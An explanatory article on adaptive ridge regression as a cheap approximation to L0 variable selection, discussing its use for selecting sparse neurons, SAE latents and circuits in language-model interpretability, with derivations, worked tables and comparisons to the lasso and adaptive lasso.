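# Reweighted ridge regression as an approximation to L0 selection in interpretability: can it recover sparse, readable features and circuits?

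## What problem is sparse selection meant to solve in interpretability?

Sparse selection is the task of choosing, from a long list of candidate variables, the few that account for some outcome. Statisticians have treated it as a regression problem since at least the 1960s. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks compute internally, face the same task because they often want to know which few parts of a large network carry a piece of information or produce a behaviour. Adaptive ridge approximates the hardest version of the task with little computation, by repeatedly solving an easy regression and adjusting its penalties. Published tests of the method use simulated data and data from fields such as genetics. No known study uses it to select neurons or other components in a language model, so the case for using it there rests on statistical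 theory, simulations with known answers and experiments with related methods.

### From activations to a short list

Suppose we want to find the few neurons in a layer of a language model that carry the information that a text is in French. Neurons are the individual units in the model's MLP layers, which transform each word or word fragment separately. The model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text, and many of them belong to neurons. Pythia 1B, a small open model, has 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 layers.

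In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to French, using passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament in nine languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over each passage and labeled the passage French or not French. Researchers can use such data to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input from activations. An ordinary probe may put weight on every neuron in the layer, but Gurnee and colleagues allowed theirs at most k neurons. With k = 1, they found single neurons that were active almost only in French text.

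Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also consider the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as candidates for selection. An SAE is a network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a latent is one dictionary entry together with its activation. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses dictionaries for one of Google's Gemma models that hold about 16,000 latents per layer, of which roughly 100 are active at once. It is not settled whether latents are a better unit than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave explanations as compact as SAE latents did when the neurons were read at the right point in the layer and scored with a good attribution method.

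When the target is a behaviour of the model rather than a property of the text, the short list is a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers credit with that behaviour. The number of candidates depends on the unit. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses coarser units and counts only 234 components.

Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, with its average or with its value on another input, and watching what changes. Faithfulness is the degree to which a selected set accounts for what the model itself computes under such interventions. Arora and colleagues make it a ratio. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". Then

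faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(whole model) − m(everything ablated)],

where "circuit alone" means that every candidate outside the circuit sits at its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to that on subject-verb agreement.

### Counting coefficients, and two cheaper penalties

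Regression gives the search for a short list an exact form. Let y hold the labels of n passages, let each column of the matrix X hold one candidate's activations, and let β hold one coefficient per candidate. The L0-penalised regression chooses β to minimise

‖y − Xβ‖²/n + λ‖β‖₀,

where the first term is the average squared error and ‖β‖₀ is the number of coefficients that are not zero. The set of candidates with nonzero coefficients is the support. The number λ acts as a price: a candidate enters the support only if it lowers the error by more than λ. For a classifier, the squared error gives way to a measure of how improbable the labels are under the fitted model, and the count stays as it is.

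Exact sparse selection is difficult because there are so many subsets to search. Choosing exactly five of 1,000 candidates means comparing about 8.25 trillion subsets, which would take around three months at a million regressions a second. Choosing five of the 8,192 neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B would take more than nine thousand years at the same rate. If the size of the support is also open, 1,000 candidates give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits.

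Better algorithms avoid checking most of the subsets, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in manageable time as the number of variables grows. *An Adaptive Ridge Procedure for L0 Regularization* (Frommlet and Nuel, 2016) puts the limit for guaranteeing the best answer in general at around fifty variables. That limit is now too low for many problems. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) reports that modern integer-programming solvers can handle hundreds and even thousands of variables. Gurnee and colleagues used such a solver for small values of k, after narrowing the list to the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The guarantee therefore covers only the neurons left on the list, and the narrowing may remove a neuron that is informative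 only in combination with others.

The older approach is to change the penalty. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values. Both penalties are convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and standard software solves either problem quickly even with many coefficients.

The effect of each penalty is easiest to see on a single coefficient. If the candidates are uncorrelated and share a common scale, the problem splits into a separate one for each candidate. In each, we choose b to minimise (z − b)² plus the penalty on b, where z is the coefficient that ordinary least squares would give.

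- Under ridge the answer is b = z/(1 + λ). Every coefficient shrinks by the same factor.
- Under the lasso the coefficient moves towards zero by λ/2 and stops there if it arrives.
- Under the L0 penalty there are only two sensible choices. Keeping b = z costs λ, and setting b = 0 costs z², so the coefficient survives, at full size, exactly when |z| is greater than √λ.

Lecture slides from ETH Zürich derive the lasso and L0 rules under the names soft and hard thresholding. With λ = 1 the three rules give these results:

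| Least-squares coefficient | Ridge | Lasso | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge halves every coefficient but sets none to zero, so all 8,192 neurons remain. The lasso does produce a short list, but it subtracts the same half unit from strong and weak candidates, so raising λ to remove more weak ones also distorts the strong ones. The L0 rule avoids that distortion, but its cutoff is abrupt. It removes a candidate with a least-squares coefficient of 0.99 and leaves one with 1.01 unchanged, so a small change in the data can change the list. Adaptive ridge keeps the easy arithmetic of ridge but gives each candidate its own λ, which it revises after every round until the total penalty resembles a count of the candidates kept.

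### Four goals for a short list

A list of five neurons labelled "French" could serve any of four purposes. It could predict the label on new text. It could recover the true support, which is the set of candidates with nonzero coefficients in the best linear predictor given unlimited data. It could identify what the model uses to handle French. Or it could be readable to a person, with an intelligible description of each neuron. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next, and the following sections take them in turn.

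Tuning the lasso for prediction can make it select the wrong variables. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) proves this for a very simple case, in which the target is correlated with exactly one variable and all the others are independent noise. If λ is set to the value that predicts new data best, the probability that the lasso selects the wrong set tends to 1 as the number of observations and the number of variables grow. The table above shows why this is plausible. Good prediction calls for a small λ, because a large one would shrink the one real coefficient too far, but a small λ lets in noise variables. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) notes that these extra variables are usually acceptable when the aim is prediction, provided their coefficients are small, but that they matter to an analyst who wants the true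 model.

The theorem concerns the lasso and is part of the case for a method closer to L0 selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann cite an earlier result that an L0-penalised regression can recover the true support if one chooses λ by predictive performance on held-out data, under conditions on how much data one holds out. However, in simulations by Hastie and colleagues, exact subset selection generally predicted better than the lasso only when the signal was strong, and predicted worse when the data were noisy.

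Support recovery concerns the relation between activations and a label that a researcher supplied. The regression does not include the model's later layers, so it does not test whether the model uses the selected activations. Some researchers have hoped that simple probes would avoid this problem. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe may infer features the network ignores.

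The evidence only partly supports that view as reported in *Probing Classifiers*. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed experimentally that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a representation can also hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

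*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) compares two ways of choosing neurons for a language in LLaMA2-7B, by how often they are active in that language and by how much they contribute to the model's output. Le and Li then set the chosen neurons to zero. On a Vietnamese reading test, the intact model scored 37.2%. It scored 38.3% without the neurons chosen by activity, 36.0% without an equal number of random neurons, and 22.3% without the neurons chosen by contribution. In Chinese, however, the neurons chosen by contribution mattered less than random ones. Neither measure therefore guarantees that the model uses the chosen neurons, so their use has to be tested by ablation.

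Models do sometimes use the features that are associated with a concept. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) ranked SAE latents only by how much more active they were in one language than in the others. Removing the top two latents for a language damaged the model's predictions in that language far more than in the rest. The French neurons of Gurnee and colleagues passed a similar test, though the effect was smaller in the larger model. Zeroing one neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. They also found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, but ablating those one at a time had very little effect.

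The selected components also need to be readable. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the phrase "social security" almost perfectly from other word combinations by adding up the activations of three neurons. But each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, so none of them means "social security" on its own. A faithful circuit of 200 neurons is also hard to read, since someone still has to work out what each neuron does. Even a component that seems to have one clear meaning can be hard to label. The French neuron, for example, also fires on French names in non-French text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes SAE latents for French that range from verb endings and function words in earlier layers to syntax and the flow of conversation in deeper ones, so "the French feature" looks more like a family of narrower features.

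### Correlation and unknown sparsity

The simple rules for a single coefficient assume uncorrelated candidates, but activations inside a network are often strongly correlated. A neuron that responds to French verb endings and another that responds to French function words will be active on the same passages, and either may serve a probe almost as well as the other. An L0 penalty then favors keeping just one. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) explains that subset selection admits a variable without shrinkage, which leaves little effect for the variables correlated with it. This is useful if the model doesn't use those other variables, but harmful if it does. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, noting that a sparse probe may miss important neurons that are redundant within its dataset. Correlation is also a problem for the lasso, whose guarantees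 of finding the true support require limits on the correlation between variables, as *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) explains. Those conditions are much stronger than the ones for good prediction.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows how many candidates belong on the list. French might occupy one neuron, five or several hundred, so there is no obvious value for k or λ. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows how the two problems can combine. It trains SAEs on artificial data with 50 correlated features, 11 of which are active at a time. SAEs trained to use 11 latents at a time learned the true features. With 5 latents, they blended correlated features together, and with 18 they also learned mixtures. Nobody knows how many features are active at a time in a real language model.

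## How does repeated ridge regression imitate an L0 penalty?

Correlated candidates and an unknown number of features would cause problems even for an exact L0 solver. Adaptive ridge addresses a separate problem, the amount of computation needed to search through subsets.

### The algorithm

Each round of adaptive ridge finds the coefficients that minimise

C(β) + λ Σ wⱼβⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the current weight of candidate j and C(β) measures how badly the model fits the data. For linear regression, Frommlet and Nuel take C(β) = ‖y − Xβ‖²/σ², the squared error divided by the variance of the noise. They also centre the labels and rescale every candidate to have mean zero and variance one. Their procedure has four steps:

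1. Set every weight to 1.
2. Solve the weighted ridge regression. In the linear case the solution is β = (XᵀX + λσ²W)⁻¹Xᵀy, where W is a diagonal matrix that holds the weights.
3. Compute new weights from the solution: wⱼ = 1/(βⱼ² + δ²), with δ = 0.00001.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coefficients stop changing.

The first round is ordinary ridge regression. Afterward, a candidate with a coefficient of 0.5 has a penalty weight of 4, and one with a coefficient of 0.01 has a penalty weight of about 10,000. The heavier penalty shrinks the small coefficient further in the next round, which raises its weight again.

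The weights have this form so that, once a coefficient β settles, its contribution to the penalty is wβ² = β²/(β² + δ²). This contribution is within a billionth of 1 for a coefficient of 0.5, still 0.9999 for a coefficient of 0.001, and only 0.0001 for a coefficient a hundred times smaller than δ. The sum of the contributions is therefore almost exactly the number of coefficients much larger than δ, and λ times that number is an L0 penalty.

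The constant δ prevents division by zero and sets the size below which a coefficient counts as absent. Frommlet and Nuel found that δ = 0 caused numerical problems, and that on standardised data the exact value of a small δ made little difference. Their general formula for the weights, wⱼ = (|βⱼ|^γ + δ^γ)^(−2/γ), also has an exponent γ, which controls how sharply a coefficient's contribution rises from 0 to 1. For a coefficient ten times as large as δ, the contribution is 0.83 with γ = 1 and 0.99 with γ = 2. In their simulations, selection improved greatly when they raised γ from 1 to 2, and higher values added little. The formula in step 3 uses γ = 2.

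When δ is positive, no coefficient becomes exactly zero. In *A Review on the Adaptive-Ridge Algorithm with several extensions*, Abergel, Bouaziz and Nuel (2023) suggest setting every final coefficient smaller than δ to zero, and the remaining candidates form the support. A researcher can force a candidate to stay by fixing its penalty weight at 0. Frommlet and Nuel did this in a genetic study of cholesterol, where they kept sex, body mass index and six other variables in the model while selecting among genetic markers. A researcher could keep passage length in a probe the same way.

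### Where the method came from

Two different methods have been called adaptive ridge. *Outcomes of the Equivalence of Adaptive Ridge with Least Absolute Shrinkage* (Grandvalet and Canu, 1998) uses the name for a form of ridge regression that produces the lasso's solution. If each weight w is 1/|β|, then the penalty term wβ² equals |β|, so repeated ridge regression ends up applying a lasso penalty. If the weights are 1/β² instead, the term equals 1 for every nonzero β, as in an L0 penalty.

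Signal processing researchers were early users of 1/β² weights. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) describes FOCUSS, an earlier algorithm by Gorodnitsky and Rao that solves reweighted least-squares problems and removes coefficients that appear to be approaching zero. Researchers in the field usually call such methods iteratively reweighted least squares.

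The version that Frommlet and Nuel studied comes from genetics. Tumour DNA often has extra or missing copies of stretches of a chromosome, so a plot of copy number along the chromosome should look like flat steps. Rippe, Meulman and Eilers (2012), in *Visualization of Genomic Changes by Segmented Smoothing Using an L0 Penalty*, wanted to penalise the number of jumps between steps, whatever their height. They smoothed the signal repeatedly, each time dividing the penalty on each squared jump by the sum of that jump's squared height in the previous round and a small constant. This typically took 20 to 40 rounds, and they acknowledged that it was not guaranteed to find the best solution. Frommlet and Nuel extended the idea to general regression.

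Broken adaptive ridge (BAR) leaves out δ and starts from a ridge regression with a separate penalty, as *Broken Adaptive Ridge Regression for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2020) explains. Statisticians have proved large-sample theorems for this version and continue to extend it. *Broken adaptive ridge method for variable selection in generalized partly linear models* (Chan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies it to genetic data on coronary artery disease. *Censored broken adaptive ridge rank regression via induced smoothing* (Seon, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for survival times.

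### One coefficient at a time

With uncorrelated candidates, we can again follow a single coefficient by hand. Let b be its least-squares value, and let x be its current value under adaptive ridge. Dividing the objective by n/σ² leaves

(b − x)² + K w x², with K = λσ²/n.

K is the price of a candidate in units of average squared error, so it corresponds to the λ of the earlier table that compared ridge, lasso and L0. The value of x that minimises this expression is b/(1 + Kw). If we insert w = 1/x² from the previous round and neglect δ, the update becomes

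new x = b x²/(x² + K).

A nonzero coefficient has settled when the new x equals the old one, which means that x² − bx + K = 0. The solutions are

x = [b ± √(b² − 4K)]/2,

and they exist only if b² is at least 4K. (For a negative b the same argument holds with the signs reversed.) If b² is smaller than 4K, the coefficient slides to zero from any starting point. If b² is larger, the greater of the two solutions attracts the coefficient and the smaller one is a dividing line. A coefficient that starts above the line moves to the greater solution, and one that starts below it goes to zero. The first round of ridge regression puts x at b/(1 + K), which is always above the line when K is less than 1. A candidate therefore survives exactly when b² exceeds 4K.

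An L0 penalty with the same λ keeps a candidate when b² exceeds K. This comparison gives Frommlet and Nuel's main theorem, that adaptive ridge with penalty λ selects the same candidates as an L0 penalty of 4λ when the candidates are uncorrelated. To imitate a given L0 penalty, a researcher should therefore divide it by four. For example, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for choosing between models, adds a penalty of log n for each candidate, so the matching adaptive ridge penalty is log(n)/4. The requirement that K be less than 1 is usually met, because K is the penalty times the noise variance, divided by the number of observations.

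The following table works through the case K = 0.1 for a strong candidate and a weaker one.

| Round | b = 0.9 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 0.774 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 0.770 | 0.150 |
| 7 | 0.770 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 0.770 | 0.0003 |
| Limit | 0.770 | 0.0000000005 |

With the same λ, the cutoff is 2√0.1 (about 0.63) for adaptive ridge and √0.1 (about 0.32) for L0. The candidate with b = 0.5 lies between them, so adaptive ridge removes it and L0 would keep it. Under adaptive ridge, its coefficient shrinks slowly at first and then very fast, because the weight grows with the inverse square of the coefficient.

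The published formulas contain two slips that could mislead anyone implementing the method. The 2015 preprint by Frommlet and Nuel gives the selection rule as b² > 8λσ²/n, but its derivation leads to a factor of 4 instead of 8. Both the preprint and the published article also introduce the penalty with a factor of λ/2, but use λ in their later equations for linear regression. If the penalty did use λ/2, the factor in the theorem would be 2 instead of 4. Scaling is also worth checking in software, since some programs multiply the squared error, the penalty or both by one half.

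The factor of four also affects how to interpret work on BAR. Chan and colleagues set λ to 2 or log n and describe these as the penalties of the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and BIC. If the factor holds approximately in their setting, these values correspond to L0 penalties of 8 and 4 log n. With 600 observations, BIC's penalty is about 6.4 per candidate, so even their "AIC" setting would be stricter than BIC.

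### Shrinkage and refitting

Unlike exact L0 selection, adaptive ridge shrinks the coefficients it keeps. The settled value x and the least-squares value b satisfy b − x = K/x, so large coefficients shrink little and those near the cutoff shrink a lot. A coefficient right at the cutoff shrinks to half its least-squares value.

The remedy is to use adaptive ridge only to choose the support, then fit an unpenalized regression on the selected candidates. The table below reuses the four coefficients that illustrated the L0 rule with a penalty of 1. Adaptive ridge uses a quarter of that penalty, K = 0.25.

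| Least-squares coefficient | L0, price 1 | Adaptive ridge, K = 0.25 | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.91 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quarter penalty and the refit together reproduce the L0 solution exactly when the candidates are uncorrelated. If the candidates are correlated, the refit still removes the shrinkage, but it can't correct a wrong choice of support.

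A researcher may want to keep some shrinkage in two cases. The first is when the data are noisy, because shrunken coefficients can then predict new data better. This is one reason the lasso beat exact subset selection in the noisier simulations of Hastie and colleagues. If prediction is the aim, it is worth comparing the shrunken and unshrunken fits on held-out data. The second case is classification in which the selected activations separate the two classes perfectly. An unpenalised logistic regression then has no finite solution, because larger coefficients always improve the fit. This can easily happen with a probe for a clear-cut property such as the language of a text, and a light ridge penalty in the refit solves the problem.

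### What the algorithm actually minimises

The argument that wβ² is close to 1 or 0 describes the penalty after the coefficients have settled. It doesn't show that the algorithm minimises a count, because each round holds the weights fixed while it changes the coefficients. The quantity that every round does lower, or at least never raises, is

G(β) = C(β) + λ Σ log(βⱼ² + δ²).

The proof relies on the fact that the logarithm curves downwards and so lies below its tangents. For any positive numbers u and v,

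log u ≤ log v + (u − v)/v.

Let v be the old value of β² + δ² for some candidate and let u be any new value. Then 1/v is the candidate's current weight, and the inequality becomes

log(β² + δ²) ≤ log(β_old² + δ²) + w(β² − β_old²).

Summing this over all candidates gives an upper bound on G that equals G at the old coefficients. Apart from terms that do not depend on β, the bound is C(β) + λ Σ wⱼβⱼ², which is the weighted ridge problem in step 2. Solving that problem minimizes the bound, so G cannot increase, because G at the new coefficients is at most the bound there, which is at most G at the old coefficients. Abergel and colleagues derive adaptive ridge this way, and Candès and colleagues had earlier used the same tangent argument for the reweighted lasso.

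A logarithm approximates a count reasonably well, but not perfectly. Abergel and colleagues rescale it so that a coefficient of 0 has a penalty of 0 and a coefficient of 1 has a penalty of 1. With δ = 0.00001, coefficients of 0.1, 0.001 and 10 have penalties of 0.8, 0.4 and 1.2. On the same scale, their lasso penalties would be 0.1, 0.001 and 10. The logarithmic penalty varies much less across these coefficients than the lasso penalty does, and it slowly gets closer to a count as δ falls.

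Like a count of nonzero coefficients, the log penalty does not depend on the units in which we measure a neuron's activation, in the sense that when δ is negligible, the possible solutions are the same apart from rescaling. Changing the units multiplies the neuron's coefficient by a constant factor, which the logarithm turns into an added constant that has no effect on the solution. The ridge regression in the first round does depend on the units, which is a reason to standardise the activations.

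A better solution to the log problem, however, can be a worse selection. In the example with K = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the function to minimise is (0.9 − x)² + 0.1 log(x² + δ²). Its value is about −0.04 at 0.770, where adaptive ridge stops, and about −1.49 next to zero. Choosing the lowest point would therefore discard a candidate that L0 selection keeps. Malioutov and Aravkin (2013), in *Iterative Log Thresholding*, describe the same situation for the log penalty behind the reweighted lasso. For a small enough δ, the global minimum for a single coefficient is always at zero, and the reweighting algorithm is useful because it reaches the other, local minimum.

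The reason is that log(β² + δ²) falls very far near zero when δ is tiny. A coefficient of 1 adds about 23λ to G compared with a coefficient of zero, whereas the theorem for uncorrelated candidates gives an effective penalty of only 4λ. Adaptive ridge achieves the lower penalty because it starts at the ridge solution, where strong candidates still have large coefficients, and descends to a nearby local minimum. Its imitation of L0 therefore depends on the starting point as well as the penalty. This also makes G a poor guide for choosing between runs. It is better to refit each support without a penalty and compare the results on the L0 criterion.

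### Starting points and lost candidates

G can have many local minima when there are many candidates, so different starting points may lead to different supports. Frommlet and Nuel give an example with 100 observations and 100 candidates, 24 of which have real effects. They compared the standard start with initial weights drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5, and found three solutions that differed by one or two candidates. The solution with the fewest errors had a BIC of 141.03, and the other two had BICs of 140.06 and 140.07. Lower BIC is better, so choosing by BIC would have rejected the most accurate of the three.

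Abergel and colleagues found much more variation than Frommlet and Nuel did. They simulated a dataset with 300 observations and 150 candidates, about 5% of which had real effects, and ran adaptive ridge from 10,000 random sets of coefficients. The gap between the highest and lowest final values of the objective was 42% of the median. When they changed the weights to approximate a lasso penalty, the gap disappeared, as expected for a convex problem. The two studies probably differ because of how the runs were started. A random coefficient of 0.01 gives a candidate an initial weight of about 10,000 before the data are used, whereas starting weights between 0.5 and 1.5 don't effectively exclude any candidate. The standard procedure's use of equal starting weights therefore probably affects the result.

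Once a candidate's coefficient reaches zero, it stays there. In any round, the new coefficient is r/(1 + Kw), where r is the candidate's least-squares coefficient for whatever the other candidates leave unexplained. If the candidate's previous coefficient was near zero, its weight w is about 1/δ², or ten billion. With K = 0.1, even a candidate with r = 1 would then receive a coefficient of about one billionth. Suppose that a neuron for French verb endings drops out because a neuron for function words covers the same passages. If the function-word neuron later drops out too, the verb neuron can't replace it. Frommlet and Nuel observed that most coefficients that vanish do so within ten rounds, and that the first few rounds usually determine which ones remain.

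A larger δ makes early mistakes easier to reverse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Sparse Optimization via Adaptively Iterative Reweighted Methods*, explain that large constants smooth out many local minima, while small ones can trap an algorithm early. For their reweighted lasso, Candès and colleagues recommend a constant slightly below the size of the coefficients one expects to find, which is far larger than 0.00001. But a large δ also weakens selection. Frommlet and Nuel's derivation shows that, in the uncorrelated case, a coefficient can have two resting points only if K is greater than 8δ². With K = 0.1, any δ above about 0.11 removes the sharp distinction between keeping and dropping a candidate. Wang and colleagues analyse methods that compromise by starting with a large δ and reducing it from round to round.

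Starting each run from the previous solution saves time when trying several values of λ, but it works only if λ increases from run to run. A run with a high λ would remove candidates that a later run with a lower λ should keep, and removed candidates cannot re-enter.

In simulations with independently drawn candidates, these problems had a modest effect on how well adaptive ridge minimised an L0 criterion. Frommlet and Nuel used 300 observations to compare it with stepwise search, which adds and removes candidates one at a time, and with two other methods. With 50 candidates, adaptive ridge matched the lowest BIC found by any of the four methods in 90% of runs, and stepwise search did so in 97%. With 500 candidates, which they first narrowed to 75, adaptive ridge matched it in 48% of runs and stepwise search in 62%. In this larger problem, adaptive ridge was still closer to the lowest BIC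 on average than stepwise search, because it missed by smaller amounts. All four methods are approximate, so the true minimum may have been lower.

### Logistic probes

Most probes predict a category, so logistic regression suits them better than linear regression. The misfit C(β) is then −2 times the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed labels. With this misfit, the weighted ridge problem no longer has a direct solution.

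Frommlet and Nuel solve it with Newton's method, which repeatedly approximates the objective by a quadratic function and moves to its minimum. Let π hold the predicted probability of "French" for each passage, and let S be a diagonal matrix with the entries π(1 − π). One step is

β ← β + (XᵀSX + λW)⁻¹[Xᵀ(y − π) − λWβ].

The ridge problem need not be fully solved between weight updates. Frommlet and Nuel take one Newton step, update the weights, and repeat, so the coefficients and weights converge together. The procedure starts with all coefficients at 0 and all weights at 1, and the first Newton step must come before the first weight update. Computing the weights from the initial zeros would give every candidate a weight of ten billion, and none could ever enter the model. The intercept, which sets the overall frequency of the label, should have a weight of 0 throughout.

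The factor of four is less reliable here. In a simulation of logistic regression with 300 observations, 50 candidates and 10 real effects, Frommlet and Nuel came closer to the BIC solution with a penalty of log(n)/5 than with log(n)/4. A factor of four worked well for Poisson regression, which models counts, but they chose six for detecting jumps in a signal. They advise running adaptive ridge over a range of penalties and keeping the support that scores best on the original L0 criterion. The factor of four is then a guide for choosing the range.

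### The cost of each round

Each round solves a system of p linear equations, where p is the number of candidates. Solving it directly takes time that grows with p³. Abergel and colleagues also tested the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution through repeated multiplications that each take time proportional to p². The two methods were about equally fast below 300 candidates, and conjugate gradient was clearly faster for larger problems.

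Very large weights can make the equations hard to solve accurately. Abergel and colleagues measured this with the condition number, which indicates how much small errors in the data may grow in the solution. In tests with a slightly different weight formula, the median condition number was about 330 million at δ = 0.00001. After they rescaled the equations by the diagonal entries of the matrix, the condition number never exceeded 9. An implementation for thousands of neurons should include this rescaling.

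Interpretability data often have more candidates than labelled examples, and a standard matrix identity then reduces the work. Let D be the diagonal matrix of inverse weights, with entries βⱼ² + δ² from the previous round. The linear solution in step 2 is also equal to

β = DXᵀ(XDXᵀ + λσ²I)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix. The system to solve now has n equations, one for each example. For 1,000 passages and the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B, the original form takes on the order of 550 billion operations per round. The alternative takes about 9 billion, most of them to compute XDXᵀ. It also avoids the huge weights, since a candidate near zero has an entry near zero in D and drops out of the calculation. Later rounds can skip such candidates and become cheaper still.

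The original form is better when there are far more examples than candidates, as when a researcher treats every word of a large corpus as an example. In linear regression, XᵀX stays the same from round to round, so a program can compute it once and reuse it. Logistic regression lacks this advantage because S changes at every step.

In Frommlet and Nuel's tests, adaptive ridge was about 24 times as fast as stepwise search in linear regression with 500 candidates, again narrowed to 75, but only about 1.3 times as fast in Poisson regression, a non-linear model. They attribute the smaller speedup to their plain R code. For large logistic problems, Chan and colleagues avoid the matrix used in Newton's method by using coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time. An existing R package implements this for BAR.

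## How does the multi-step adaptive lasso differ?

The multi-step adaptive lasso (MSA-lasso) reweights its penalties as adaptive ridge does, but each round is a lasso regression. A lasso can set coefficients exactly to zero, so every round produces a short list of features, whereas adaptive ridge needs a cutoff at the end to produce one.

Bühlmann and Meier (2008), in *Discussion*, a short commentary on another statistics paper, proposed this procedure:

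1. Set every weight to 1.
2. Fit a lasso in which candidate j has the penalty λwⱼ|βⱼ|, using the λ that predicts best on validation data.
3. Compute new weights from the solution: wⱼ = 1/|βⱼ|.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds, with a new λ each time.

Once a coefficient settles, w|β| equals 1 if it is nonzero, so the penalty again resembles a count. A coefficient of zero gets an infinite weight and can never return, which means that the list can only stay the same or get shorter. (The printed formula for the weights uses coefficients from one round too early, which would leave the second round undefined. Step 3 follows the description in the text.)

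### Earlier versions of the reweighted lasso

The first round of MSA-lasso is an ordinary lasso, and the second is the adaptive lasso, which Zou (2006) introduced in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*. Zou's weights are 1/|β|^γ, where β is an initial estimate of the coefficient, such as the least-squares estimate, and γ is a positive number. As the amount of data grows, the initial estimates for irrelevant candidates approach zero, so their weights grow without limit, while the weights of relevant candidates converge to finite values.

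Zou used this to prove an "oracle" property. With enough data, the adaptive lasso selects the true support with probability close to 1 and estimates its coefficients as well as if the support were known in advance. The proof assumes a fixed number of candidates and a λ that changes with the sample size at a suitable rate. It doesn't show that tuning for prediction will produce such a λ.

*One-Step Sparse Estimates in Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood Models* (Zou and Li, 2008), the paper that Bühlmann and Meier were discussing, derives almost the same method differently. It takes a penalty that is hard to minimise, replaces its curve with a tangent line at an initial estimate, and solves the resulting weighted lasso once. For the log penalty, the slope of the tangent is 1/|β|, so this one-step estimator is an adaptive lasso with γ = 1. Zou and Li use an unpenalised fit as the initial estimate.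 That fit has no unique solution when candidates outnumber observations, so Bühlmann and Meier use the lasso instead.

Zou and Li tested the one-step estimator on simulated data with 12 candidates, three of them real, and chose λ by cross-validation. In linear regression with 50 observations, it found exactly the right set in 56% of runs, compared with 58% for an exhaustive search using BIC. In the other 44%, the one-step estimator found all three real candidates plus some noise. In logistic regression with 200 observations, which is closer to a typical probe, the one-step estimator was right in 52% of runs and the exhaustive search in 80%. Part of this gap probably comes from the tuning, since a λ chosen for prediction tends to let in noise.

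The reweighted L1 method of Candès and colleagues uses the weights 1/(|β| + ε). The ε keeps the weight of a zero coefficient finite, so a candidate that drops out can come back. In 5,000 simulated datasets with 72 observations and 256 candidates, eight of them real, they applied this reweighting to the Dantzig selector, a close relative of the lasso. On average, false positives fell from 3.25 to 0.50, while the number of real candidates found barely changed, from 7.86 to 7.80. In a separate test without noise, however, reweighting helped very little when all the real coefficients had the same size. Candès and colleagues suggest that large coefficients normally help because the first round identifies them easily, and lowering their penalties then makes the small ones easier to find. If several neurons encoded French about equally strongly, reweighting might not have this advantage.

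### The same resting points by a faster route

A single coefficient shows how closely the two methods are related. As before, let b be its least-squares value and x its current value. To put the lasso on the same scale as adaptive ridge, we minimise

(b − x)² + 2Kw|x|.

The factor of 2 is there because adaptive ridge in effect penalises log β², which is twice log |β|. With w = 1/x from the previous round and b positive, the update is

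new x = max(0, b − K/x).

A nonzero coefficient settles when x = b − K/x, or x² − bx + K = 0. This is the same equation as for adaptive ridge, so the two methods have the same nonzero resting points. If K is less than 1 and stays fixed, they also keep the same candidates, namely those for which b² exceeds 4K. Here are their paths for K = 0.1:

| Round | b = 0.9, ridge | b = 0.9, lasso | b = 0.5, ridge | b = 0.5, lasso |
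|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.455 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.337 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.774 | 0.771 | 0.266 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.771 | 0.770 | 0.207 | 0 |

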